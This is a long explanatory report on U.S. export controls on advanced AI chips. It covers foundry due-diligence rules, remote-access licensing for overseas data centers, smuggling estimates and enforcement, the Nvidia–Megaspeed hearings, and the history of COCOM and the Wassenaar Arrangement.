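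Within days of the ban, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. A year later, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) exempted Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied and partner countries. The ban now mostly affects Americans employed by Chinese companies, who must get a license, change jobs or give up their U.S. status.

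The legal basis for restricting Americans' support for advanced chip production is indirect. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) lets BIS restrict Americans' help with foreign weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, but does not mention chip factories. BIS therefore notified Americans that supporting advanced chip production could amount to supporting such weapons. Weapons designers do use supercomputers, which rely on advanced chips, but most chips from an advanced factory go into phones and other civilian products.

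### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, found a TSMC-made die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuit) inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. TSMC traced a matching design to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped shipping to it. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, directly or indirectly. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

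U.S. officials told Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had them. That would be enough for about a million units of Huawei's next processor, the 910C, which uses two dies.

The foreign direct product rule already required a license for these dies, but the requirement depends on what the manufacturer knows. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a customer's contract may forbid the foundry from examining the design file, and performance is hard to judge even from the file. The customer may also send the dies to another company for packaging, which can combine several dies into a more powerful product.

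Since 2023, BIS had told foundries to treat any order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign and investigate it. But BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the limits in 3A090, so a dishonest customer could stay under 50 billion and still get an AI chip.

### A test the foundry can check

The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 reversed the burden of proof with its presumption that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a. "Advanced" has the same meaning here as in the ban on American support for Chinese plants. BIS chose facts that the manufacturer can verify without trusting the customer. The foundry knows which process it used, and it can estimate the number of transistors from their density and the size of the die. For a process that fits 100 million transistors into a square millimeter and a die of 200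 square millimeters, the estimate is:

100 million × 200 = 20 billion transistors

A die with 20 billion transistors is below the rule's basic limit of 30 billion, but a package with two of them has 40 billion and is over it. BIS therefore accepts a transistor count only from a foundry that packages the chip itself outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, or from a packaging company on an approved list.

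The original list had 24 packaging companies. BIS also approved 33 chip designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, and the presumption doesn't apply to their chips. Other designers from Taiwan and many allied countries could get temporary "authorized" status if their foundry reported on them every quarter. The foundry fills in a questionnaire for each designer about signs of a front company, such as a customer that pays too much or gives a freight company as the final destination. Since April 13, 2026, a designer has had to apply for full approval to get authorized status, which then lasts 180 days.

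The November 2026 rule stopped many designers from using the transistor count to overcome the presumption. The change applies to designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in one of the five countries that BIS considers a high diversion risk, such as Singapore, or in one of the EAR's country groups of concern, which include China and Russia. These companies can now overcome the presumption only with approved or authorized status, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in South Korea's *Electronic Times*. The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips in pieces that each stay under the transistor limit.

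The effect on Chinese designers could be much broader than that aim. BIS does not grant approved status to companies headquartered in China, so they appear to have no way left to overcome the presumption. In 2025, the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi introduced a phone processor, made by TSMC, with about 19 billion transistors. A transistor count could clear a chip like that under the old wording, but TSMC would now seem to need a license, even though nobody would build an AI data center from phone chips.

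The change will also burden honest companies elsewhere. A small design company in Singapore can still apply for approval, but until it gets it, its foundry needs a license for chips that used to pass on a simple count. 이 reports that smaller designers mainly used that route and that the change could hurt South Korean manufacturers. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are South Korean, including Samsung.

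### Whether Washington may regulate foreign factories

International law mainly allows a country to regulate what happens on its territory and what its own citizens and companies do. When a Taiwanese company makes a chip in Taiwan and sells it to a Chinese company, neither basis gives the United States authority. European governments raised this objection in 1982, when President Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology to build equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. They argued that goods and technology have no nationality. A Dutch court agreed in a related case and ordered an American company's Dutch subsidiary to deliver seismic equipment bound for the Soviet Union. Reagan withdrew the restrictions in November 1982.

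The United States replies that it is setting conditions on the use of its own technology. A foundry that buys American machines knows that American export law applies to them, and it can buy others if it objects. This argument is reasonable for machines sold since 2020 but weaker for those bought earlier, when no rule prevented a foundry from using them to make chips for Huawei. The United States also claims a right to protect its security against acts abroad. Other countries accept that principle for offenses such as espionage and counterfeiting currency, but its use against commercial chip sales is much more contested.

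American law is more favorable to BIS, though not entirely clear. ECRA authorizes controls on items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", whether Americans or foreigners trade them. The act has no express provision that makes a chip such an item because an American machine etched it. A challenger could argue that an agency needs clearer authorization from Congress to regulate foreign factories. But ECRA exempts most of BIS's decisions from ordinary court review, and a foundry that depends on American suppliers has little to gain from suing.

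There is also a practical reason for this reach. If the controls stopped at the U.S. border, a Chinese company could order the same AI chip from a foreign factory full of American machines, and American chip companies would lose the sale. This explains why the United States wants the power but doesn't establish a right to it. The exemptions for allies do more to answer the legal complaint, because they let the Dutch and Japanese governments regulate their own companies. They also put pressure on other countries to adopt similar controls, since doing so improves their chance of an exemption. The MATCH Act, a bill to align allied controls on chipmaking equipment, would add to that pressure.

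Other critics accept that the rules are lawful but think them unwise. Reinsch and Junusova (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, argue that the controls push China to replace American chip design software and services with its own, which would eventually undermine American leadership. Reinsch has inside experience of the controls, having run the Commerce Department's export control bureau in the 1990s. Companies in friendly countries also have an incentive to replace U.S. suppliers, because doing so can keep them outside U.S. jurisdiction.

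How easily a manufacturer can avoid the rule by not using American tools depends on the version of the rule. A foundry can't easily make advanced AI chips without American machines, so the version for AI chips is hard to avoid. The Huawei version also covers ordinary goods such as hard disk drives. Manufacturers of those goods can often find tools elsewhere, and each sale they lose gives them another reason to look.

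## Rented computing, smuggling and enforcement

A Chinese AI company that can't get a license to bring advanced chips into China has had three other ways to use them. It can rent chips in a foreign data center, which U.S. rules did not restrict until November 2026 and still allow on a small scale. It can have a subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia buy the chips, which has required a U.S. license since November 2023. Or it can buy chips smuggled into China in violation of U.S. law.

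Renting chips remotely and smuggling them call for different remedies, though news reports often describe both as "chips reaching China". A rented chip never enters China, and its owner can cut the customer off. That control is lost once a chip is smuggled into the country. An inspector who finds every chip in its proper rack in Malaysia has ruled out smuggling, but still does not know who uses the chips over the internet.

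### Why renting was outside the rules

Export law deals with items that move. When an engineer in Shanghai logs in to a server in Jakarta, data and results travel between them, but the chips stay in Jakarta. For this reason, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the agency also took the view that a company letting foreigners use a program on its American server was not exporting the program, provided they couldn't download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

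This was a sensible position in 2009, because huge numbers of ordinary businesses rent servers and BIS could not have licensed every foreign customer. But a company can train an AI model on rented chips and take the model home when the rental ends. In November 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta. An Indonesian telecommunications company owned the chips, so the arrangement was legal, even though INF Tech would have needed a license to buy the same chips for a data center in Shanghai.

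Renting leaves the U.S. government some leverage, because a foreign owner that wants more American chips has a reason to obey American rules, but that leverage was of little use while no rule covered the rental.

### Purchases by foreign subsidiaries

Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to any destination if the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5, which includes China. A sale to a Chinese internet company's Malaysian subsidiary, for example, needs a license.

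In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement for the most powerful chips, those in 3A090.a, into a new worldwide licensing system. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, which left exporters unsure whether BIS had also dropped the older requirement. The uncertainty applied only to the most powerful chips, because BIS had left the requirement for the weaker chips in 3A090.b where it was.

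By May 2026, an unsigned paper warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened" was circulating in Washington. BIS responded on May 31 with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which said that the license requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule and still applied everywhere outside the United States. But the guidance allowed "bona fide" data center operators to keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice.

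Sources disagree about whether there was ever a gap in the rules. A BIS spokesperson said the requirements had been in place since 2023, according to Tolomia (2026) in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*, an article based on Reuters' reporting, but NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* blames the Commerce Department for creating an opening in May 2025. Officials also argued about it among themselves, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Lawyers mostly took a middle position. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes an ambiguity that the guidance closed. Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reported that Beijing criticized the guidance but that lawyers saw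 it as more a clarification than a new restriction.

BIS has the better legal argument. Declining to enforce a rule doesn't repeal it, and BIS says it only ever waived the requirements that were new in January 2025. But its critics' account is probably closer to what happened in practice. BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and took a year to explain that it meant only part of it, so it should have expected some companies to ship in the meantime.

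Nobody has published a reliable count of those shipments. A single unnamed source in the chip supply chain gave Reuters an estimate in the hundreds of thousands. Nvidia said the guidance didn't affect it, because Commerce had already notified it of the requirement by letter. If so, the confusion would mainly have affected other sellers, such as server makers and distributors.

BIS ended the guidance by pointing to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations, so it may regard some of the past sales as illegal. Criminal charges would be difficult, though, because prosecutors have to prove that a seller broke the law willfully, and the seller could cite the May 2025 announcement.

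### A license for the data center

The interim final rule of November 19, 2026 extended the controls to rentals without reversing the 2009 opinion. An exporter needs a license for chips going to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the data center will rent a significant amount of computing to companies from Macau or a D:5 country. Officials review these license applications case by case.

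The rule is "interim final," which means that it took effect at once, while BIS accepts comments until January 19, 2027. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

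"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), added up across the chips that serve these customers. An H200 has a TPP of 15,824:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

A data center can therefore supply Chinese companies with about 758 H200s, or 95 standard servers of eight chips each, before anyone needs a license. At $30,000 apiece, the chips would cost about $23 million. For Nvidia's newer B300, with a TPP of 60,000, the limit is 200 chips, which would fit in three racks.

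This is far less than the leading developers use, but still substantial. At the speeds assumed in the first section, 758 H200s would need nearly four years for a training run the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 model's and about 126 days for one the size of DeepSeek-V3's. INF Tech's reported arrangement in Jakarta totals roughly 92 million TPP, almost eight times the limit, so the chips for a similar deal would now need a license.

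BIS adds "linked data centers" together, so an operator can't stay under the limit just by spreading one customer's work across several linked buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. The limit applies to each data center or linked group, not to the total a Chinese company rents around the world.

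If a data center takes on a large Chinese customer after receiving its chips, the owner or operator needs the license, even if it had no part in the original export. Chip sellers, foundries and data centers must all investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. In the export regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely, and BIS can infer it from a company's willful avoidance of the facts, so a seller that never asks who will rent the chips may still be found to have known.

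Data center operators will find it hard to identify the end users behind layers of resellers. The rule covers computing that reaches a Chinese company indirectly, so operators have to know their customers' customers. Cloud companies normally avoid looking at what customers run, partly because those customers insist on privacy.

### Recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video on a social media app or suggests products in an online store. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is important to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which run social media apps and online stores outside China.

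A reasonable argument for the exemption is that without it, a Chinese-owned shopping app in Brazil might need government permission to rank products, and the United States would gain little from that. But the exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips, and the same chips can train a language model overnight. A data center could monitor how its customer uses them, since training a large model and ranking videos put different demands on processors and networks, though it would be policing a customer it wants to keep.

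### Five countries and a deadline

The rule's separate license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the data center's customers are. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. BIS also restored the pre-AI Diffusion Rule license requirements for several other groups of countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

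Under the exemption for American companies, Microsoft could equip a data center in Malaysia without this license if the seller reports the shipments, while a Malaysian company doing the same would have to apply. Microsoft would still need a license to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP there to Chinese companies. BIS can more easily punish American companies for misusing the chips, which is a fair reason to treat them differently. But the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, and Malaysia may see that as its real purpose.

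Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the limit must get a license within 90 days of November 19, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS can take that long or longer to decide an application, so an operator that applied on the first day could still be waiting at the deadline. Oddly, BIS warns that it may restrict a company later instead of stating whether continuing to serve a customer is illegal. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier data center deployments "significant but contestable".

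Commerce says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements, a lower status in the export control system or sanctions on local companies. It has not set a date by which governments must act. Malaysia and Singapore sell a lot of electronics to the United States, so import restrictions could cost them more than losing AI chips would.

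### Megaspeed and the Nvidia hearings

The rule came out amid increased concern about Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia.

Megaspeed is accused of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). Before November 2026, that would ordinarily have been legal. Megaspeed is also accused of diverting chips to China, which would have been a crime without a license.

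Press estimates of Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed range from more than $7 billion to $12 billion. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) gives the higher figure. These estimates don't show how many chips, if any, went on to China.

Jensen Huang answered questions from House members in private for 11 hours on December 1, 2026, and testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee two days later. He has admitted the following:

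- Smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the committee, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.
- His earlier denials of diversion no longer reflect what he believes. This comes from Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who described the private interview afterward.
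- Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspecting its data centers. Huang said that Megaspeed did not seem to want the inspectors to look at some of the boxes.

He denies that Nvidia sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China or would do so. He said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed did not divert chips. U.S. officials reportedly suspect Alice Huang of ties to Chinese intelligence. He said he had not believed she was an intelligence asset and had never given her confidential information.

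In her opening statement, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of lying about diversion to the public and investors, and "perhaps" to regulators (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She also asked whether Nvidia's license applications had understated the risk that the Chinese military would use its chips. Huang denied lying and said Nvidia had argued that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology.

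Some of his answers were hard to reconcile. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, according to the House committee's Republican majority, on Tuesday he couldn't recall or didn't know why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. On Thursday he gave the Senate a reason. He may have checked in between, but it would be strange for a chief executive to forget an inspection that ended a relationship worth billions of dollars.

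BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter telling it that it needs a license to supply a particular customer. Nvidia says that it never received one about Megaspeed and that it blocked the company voluntarily. Commerce had asked for Nvidia's records of sales to Megaspeed a month before the block, so Nvidia knew by then that investigators were interested. The request did not require Nvidia to stop selling to Megaspeed, though Commerce could have ordered it to.

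Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Banking Committee, has told Commerce to preserve its records and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025. The letters could help or hurt Nvidia. If Commerce gave no warning, Huang's account of what Nvidia knew becomes more believable, and the department has more to explain.

### Who enforces the controls

BIS has its own federal agents, who can make arrests, and officers posted abroad who visit foreign buyers. Homeland Security Investigations pursues smuggling networks, and Customs and Border Protection can stop shipments at the port. The FBI investigates cases that may involve a foreign intelligence service. These agencies share information through a coordination center that President Obama created in 2010, one of the parts of the Gates reform plan that took effect.

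Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. Under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), a person who willfully violates the controls can be imprisoned for up to 20 years and fined up to $1 million for each violation. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent, up to $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. BIS can also cut a company off from American exports, which may do more damage than a fine.

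Large companies have mostly been penalized for selling chip design software and chipmaking equipment. In July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for selling chip design tools to a Chinese military university. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over equipment that went to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. That penalty was about twice the value of the equipment, which is roughly the maximum allowed.

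Prosecutions over AI chips have become more frequent and much larger. On December 8, 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. President Trump announced H200 sales to China the same day. Selling the chips without a license was still a crime, but prosecutors will find it harder to persuade a jury that an H200 in China is a grave danger when the government is willing to license the sale.

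In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert servers to China. Prosecutors valued the servers in the alleged scheme at about $2.5 billion. Scott's letter to Commerce also covers records on Super Micro.

BIS has few investigators for the amount of trade they cover. In early 2025, it had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, where companies were building data centers with tens of thousands of chips. The larger budget it has requested would help, but hiring and training agents takes time, and many of the people who arrange these sales are in countries where American agents can't arrest them.

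### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers and journalists have estimated the number from court cases, advertisements, company records and conversations with dealers. Their estimates differ widely.

- The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. It had to infer the total from scattered evidence, which explains the enormous range.
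- The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. It relied on sales contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the deals. At $30,000 to $60,000 a chip, that is about 17,000 to 33,000 chips.
- In December 2026, Nanos and colleagues put the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, measured by the power they use. Their source is the data of SemiAnalysis, the research company that published the article.

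The SemiAnalysis figure of 1.5 gigawatts represents between 750,000 and 1.1 million chips, if it covers servers, networking and cooling as well as the chips themselves. Including its share of that equipment, an H100 needs about 1,400 watts and a newer Blackwell chip needs about 2,000.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. The think tank's covers one year, when the trade was younger, while the SemiAnalysis figure appears to be a running total. All of them have weaknesses. Dealers exaggerate their stock, and several may advertise the same servers. Estimates based on shipments to Southeast Asia may include chips that stayed there and that Chinese companies were lawfully renting. The estimates could also be too low, because the most successful smugglers leave the least evidence.

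Even the cautious estimates of smuggling are large compared with legal trade. The think tank's median estimate for 2024 is seven times the number of licensed H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had received by mid-August 2026. The Texas case involved only about 5,300 chips, assuming a price of $30,000 each.

### Checking where a chip is

A seller can make smuggling harder by adding a feature that checks a chip's location. Satellite positioning works badly inside a data center and is easy to fake. In 2024, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, described a better method based on how long a chip takes to answer a message.

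Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the round trip takes 2 milliseconds:

2 × 200 ÷ 2 = 200 kilometers

The chip must be within about 200 kilometers of Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A cheat can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. The secret key stops a different chip from answering in its place.

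The location check is approximate. Network delays can make a chip look suspicious even when it is where it should be, and a chip with no internet connection can't respond at all. But even uncertain results can help investigators choose which of several hundred data centers to visit, and 2,000 chips that suddenly stop responding would be a good reason to go. By Huang's account, the inspectors' access at Megaspeed depended partly on the host, whereas a location check would not have required anyone to open a box.

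Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had developed and deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. When Nvidia introduced monitoring software of this kind in December 2025, installing it was optional. A smuggler would not install it, so a voluntary system mainly helps honest companies show that they follow the rules.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Within six months of becoming law, it would require controlled chips to have a way to verify their location. Sellers that learned of diversion or tampering would have to tell BIS. The bill leaves the choice of verification method to the industry.

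Nvidia's strongest objection concerns trust. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, and Nvidia replied that its chips had none. Foreign customers may not want to buy hardware that sends information to the U.S. government, and hackers can target any hidden control. The objection is much stronger against a remote off switch than against a location check. A chip that signs a random number reveals roughly where it is and nothing about what it is computing. Requiring only a location check seems worth the modest burden, as long as the government publishes the design so that customers can verify its limits.

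Location checks would not prevent the rental of computing power, because the rented chips are where they are supposed to be. The checks also would not reveal that a Malaysian buyer has a Chinese parent company.

### Controlling remote access itself

The Remote Access Security Act would address rental by amending ECRA so that BIS could require a license for using a controlled item over a network, as it already can for shipping one. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026. Nanos and colleagues still listed it in December among upcoming legislation.

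The November rule makes the bill less urgent but not redundant. The rule works through exports and transfers abroad, so it doesn't cover chips that have never left the United States, such as processors a Chinese company rents in Virginia. It also depends on BIS treating a foreign data center that accepts a new customer as having transferred its chips to a new end use, even though the chips haven't moved. That is a plausible reading of the regulations, but Congress could remove any doubt that BIS has this power.

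The main argument against the bill is its breadth. Nearly every company with an internet business uses rented computers, and a future administration could use the new power against far more than large AI training runs. Foreign customers might move to Chinese cloud companies for fear of losing access. Congress could address much of this concern by writing a computing threshold into the act. A fixed threshold would go out of date, as BIS's chip limits have, so lawmakers would need to let BIS raise it but not abolish it.

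## What the Wassenaar Arrangement does

A U.S. export ban achieves little if a German or Japanese company can sell the buyer an equivalent machine. Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), compared controls by a single country to "damming half the river", as Reinsch recalls in CSIS's *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!* Since 1950 the United States has therefore tried to agree with other governments on what to control, first through COCOM, a secretive Cold War committee, and since 1996 through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members decide by consensus.

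### An embargo run from Paris

COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was meant to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet Union, its allies and China. Its 17 members were the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan and Australia. About 30 staff worked in an annex of the U.S. embassy in Paris, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*.

The members signed no treaty and kept the committee secret until 1953. They never published its lists, so scholars had to reconstruct them by comparing the members' national lists. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey 2023) explains that secrecy made it easier for European governments to take part, because some faced opposition at home and all risked Soviet retaliation.

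A member that wanted to sell the most tightly controlled goods to a communist country needed the consent of every other member. The United States blocked more of these sales than any other member and also asked for the most exceptions. The members also disagreed about the embargo's purpose. The United States often wanted to hold back the whole Soviet economy, and it had few sales there to lose. The Europeans wanted to block only goods with a clear military use, and from the mid-1950s they mostly got their way.

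The veto worked only if companies told their governments the truth. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers, after describing them to Japanese officials as a simpler model. A Norwegian state company, Kongsberg, supplied the computerized controllers. U.S. officials later said the sale had helped make Soviet submarines quieter.

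After the Soviet Union collapsed, many U.S. allies saw COCOM as an obstacle to bringing Russia into the world economy. The members dissolved it on March 31, 1994, and kept using its lists at home while they negotiated a replacement.

### A forum with no target

The Wassenaar Arrangement takes its name from a suburb of The Hague, where governments agreed to create it in December 1995. It began work the next year with 33 members, including Russia. India became the 42nd member in December 2017. China is not a member and could join only if all 42 agreed.

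| | COCOM | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Communist countries | None |
| Control lists | Secret | Public |
| Changes to the lists | Every member must agree | Every member must agree |
| Sale of a very sensitive item | Any member could block it | The exporting state decides alone |
| Sale that another member has refused to license | Forbidden | Allowed, but the seller's government must tell the others |

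The Wassenaar Arrangement's stated aim is to prevent destabilizing build-ups of weapons. Its members agreed in the founding document, the *Initial Elements* (1996), not to direct it against any particular country or bloc, or use it to obstruct genuine civilian trade. A member can still refuse every export license for China, but it can't cite the arrangement as a mandate for slowing China's chip industry.

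The commitments are political, so no court can enforce them and no inspector checks whether members keep them. The plenary, the main decision-making body, normally meets in Vienna each December. Before that, technical specialists in the Experts Group debate the wording of the lists, and a General Working Group handles policy. Licensing and enforcement officers hold their own yearly meeting. Decisions require consensus, so one government can block a change that the other 41 want. Russia has blocked several additions to the lists, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

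The munitions list has 22 categories, from small arms to warships. The dual-use list contains more than 1,000 items, according to the chapter *Wassenaar Arrangement*, which the arrangement's secretariat wrote for the World Trade Organization. The dual-use list's nine categories match categories 1 to 9 of the U.S. Commerce Control List, which also has a category 0 for nuclear items.

Members choose dual-use items by considering whether a product is important to military capability, whether countries outside the arrangement also sell it, and whether governments can describe it clearly and control its export in practice. They also remove items. In December 2025 they dropped certain temperature sensors and underwater lights that they judged to have no military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

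### What members tell each other

Some dual-use items are also on a Sensitive List, and a few of those are on a Very Sensitive List. The more sensitive the item, the more a government has to report.

Suppose Germany refuses to license a laser for a buyer in China. If the laser is on the basic list only, Germany includes the refusal in totals that it reports twice a year. If the laser is on the Sensitive List, Germany must report the refusal individually within 60 days. It must also report totals twice a year for the Sensitive List exports it approves.

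Italy may then license an Italian company to sell the same kind of laser to the same buyer. If it does so within three years of the German refusal, it has to tell all the other members, but it has up to 60 days after the approval to do so, and the laser could be in China by then.

Members' reports cover only exports to countries outside the arrangement. Members report certain sales to China, for example, but have no duty to report the same sales to Russia, which is a member. They keep the reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often one member approves a sale that another has refused.

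Members promise "extreme vigilance" for items on the Very Sensitive List. The United States responded by barring exporters from using several license exceptions for these items, according to BIS's guide *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*. BIS also has its own Sensitive List, with descriptions taken directly from Wassenaar's, as CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 774* shows. American companies must report some exports of these items to BIS, which gives the government the figures it needs for its own reports.

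### From Vienna to U.S. law

Entry 3.D.6 on the dual-use list covers software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors. In these transistors, the gate, which switches the current on and off, surrounds the channel that carries it. This design reduces leakage at very small sizes, and the leading manufacturers have adopted it for their newest chips.

A list change starts when a government submits a proposal, which the Experts Group then works on over several meetings during the year. In the United States, BIS consults advisory committees that include engineers from industry. Wassenaar members keep their discussions confidential, so there is no public record of who proposed 3.D.6 or who resisted it.

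The plenary adopted the entry on chip-design software in December 2021. The entry, which appears in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022), is fairly narrow. It covers a program only if it is specially designed for developing gate-all-around chips and either turns a description of the chip's logic into a physical layout or optimizes the chip's power use or timing.

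No American needed a license under the plenary's decision until BIS wrote the entry into the Commerce Control List, where 3.D.6 became 3D006. BIS published the rule on August 15, 2022, along with controls on three other technologies from the same plenary, but delayed the software control by 60 days to hear from industry. It moved relatively quickly because it judged that all four met the test for "emerging or foundational" technologies, a category Congress created in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA).

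The Bureau of Industry and Security did not implement the plenary's other changes until February 2023, when it issued a second rule. In the 14 months between the plenary and that rule, Nvidia announced the H100, began selling it, and designed the A800 to get around new U.S. controls.

The delay between agreement and adoption varies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took just over four months to adopt the computer-performance formula that members had agreed on in December 2005. Some changes need an extra step. Before BIS could raise the limit for high-performance computers after the 2015 plenary, the president had to report to Congress, which he did in June 2016, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*, the U.S. rule that made the change.

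Other members have their own procedures, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page says that changes may take effect on different dates in different states. For a year or more after a plenary, an item may therefore need a license in one member state but not in another. The UK government's *UK Export Control List* (2025) uses margin marks to show which entries come from Wassenaar's sensitive lists.

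### Where U.S. entries come from

The United States has committed to controlling every item on both Wassenaar lists, as the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in a 2023 rule. The United States can also control other items, alone or with partners.

| U.S. entry | What it covers | Who agreed to it | Effect abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D006 | Software for designing gate-all-around chips | All Wassenaar members | Every member has promised to control the same software |
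| 3A090 | Advanced AI chips and high-bandwidth memory | The United States alone | No other government has to follow, so BIS relies on its rules for foreign-made goods |
| 3E905 | Know-how for developing or making gate-all-around chips | The United States and like-minded states | Exporters can often skip the license for countries with matching controls |

Two of these entries concern the same kind of transistor but were added in different ways. The control on design software went through Wassenaar in 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) added the control on manufacturing know-how in September 2024. That rule also covered quantum computers and 3D printing, and it followed controls that partner governments had already adopted.

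The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the U.S. entry for AI chips by pointing to China's military modernization. That would make the entry hard to adopt in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is not directed at any particular country. The members could still list AI chips because of their military uses in general, and BIS gave the entry a Wassenaar-style number in the hope that they would. But every member, including Russia, would have to agree.

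The origin of an entry isn't always clear. The factor of 0.35 that BIS used in its lithography formula until 2023 came from the Wassenaar list. BIS then lowered the factor, which made part of the shared entry stricter in the US.

### Whether the lists cover AI

The Wassenaar lists contain no entry for general-purpose AI models or their weights. They cover many chips, but mostly those for radar, communications, satellites and other equipment with obvious military uses. One entry covers radiation-hardened chips, with a limit of 5,000 grays, which equals the 500,000 rads in the U.S. entry 3A001. Others cover fast converters between analog and digital signals, microwave amplifiers and chips that customers can reconfigure after buying them.

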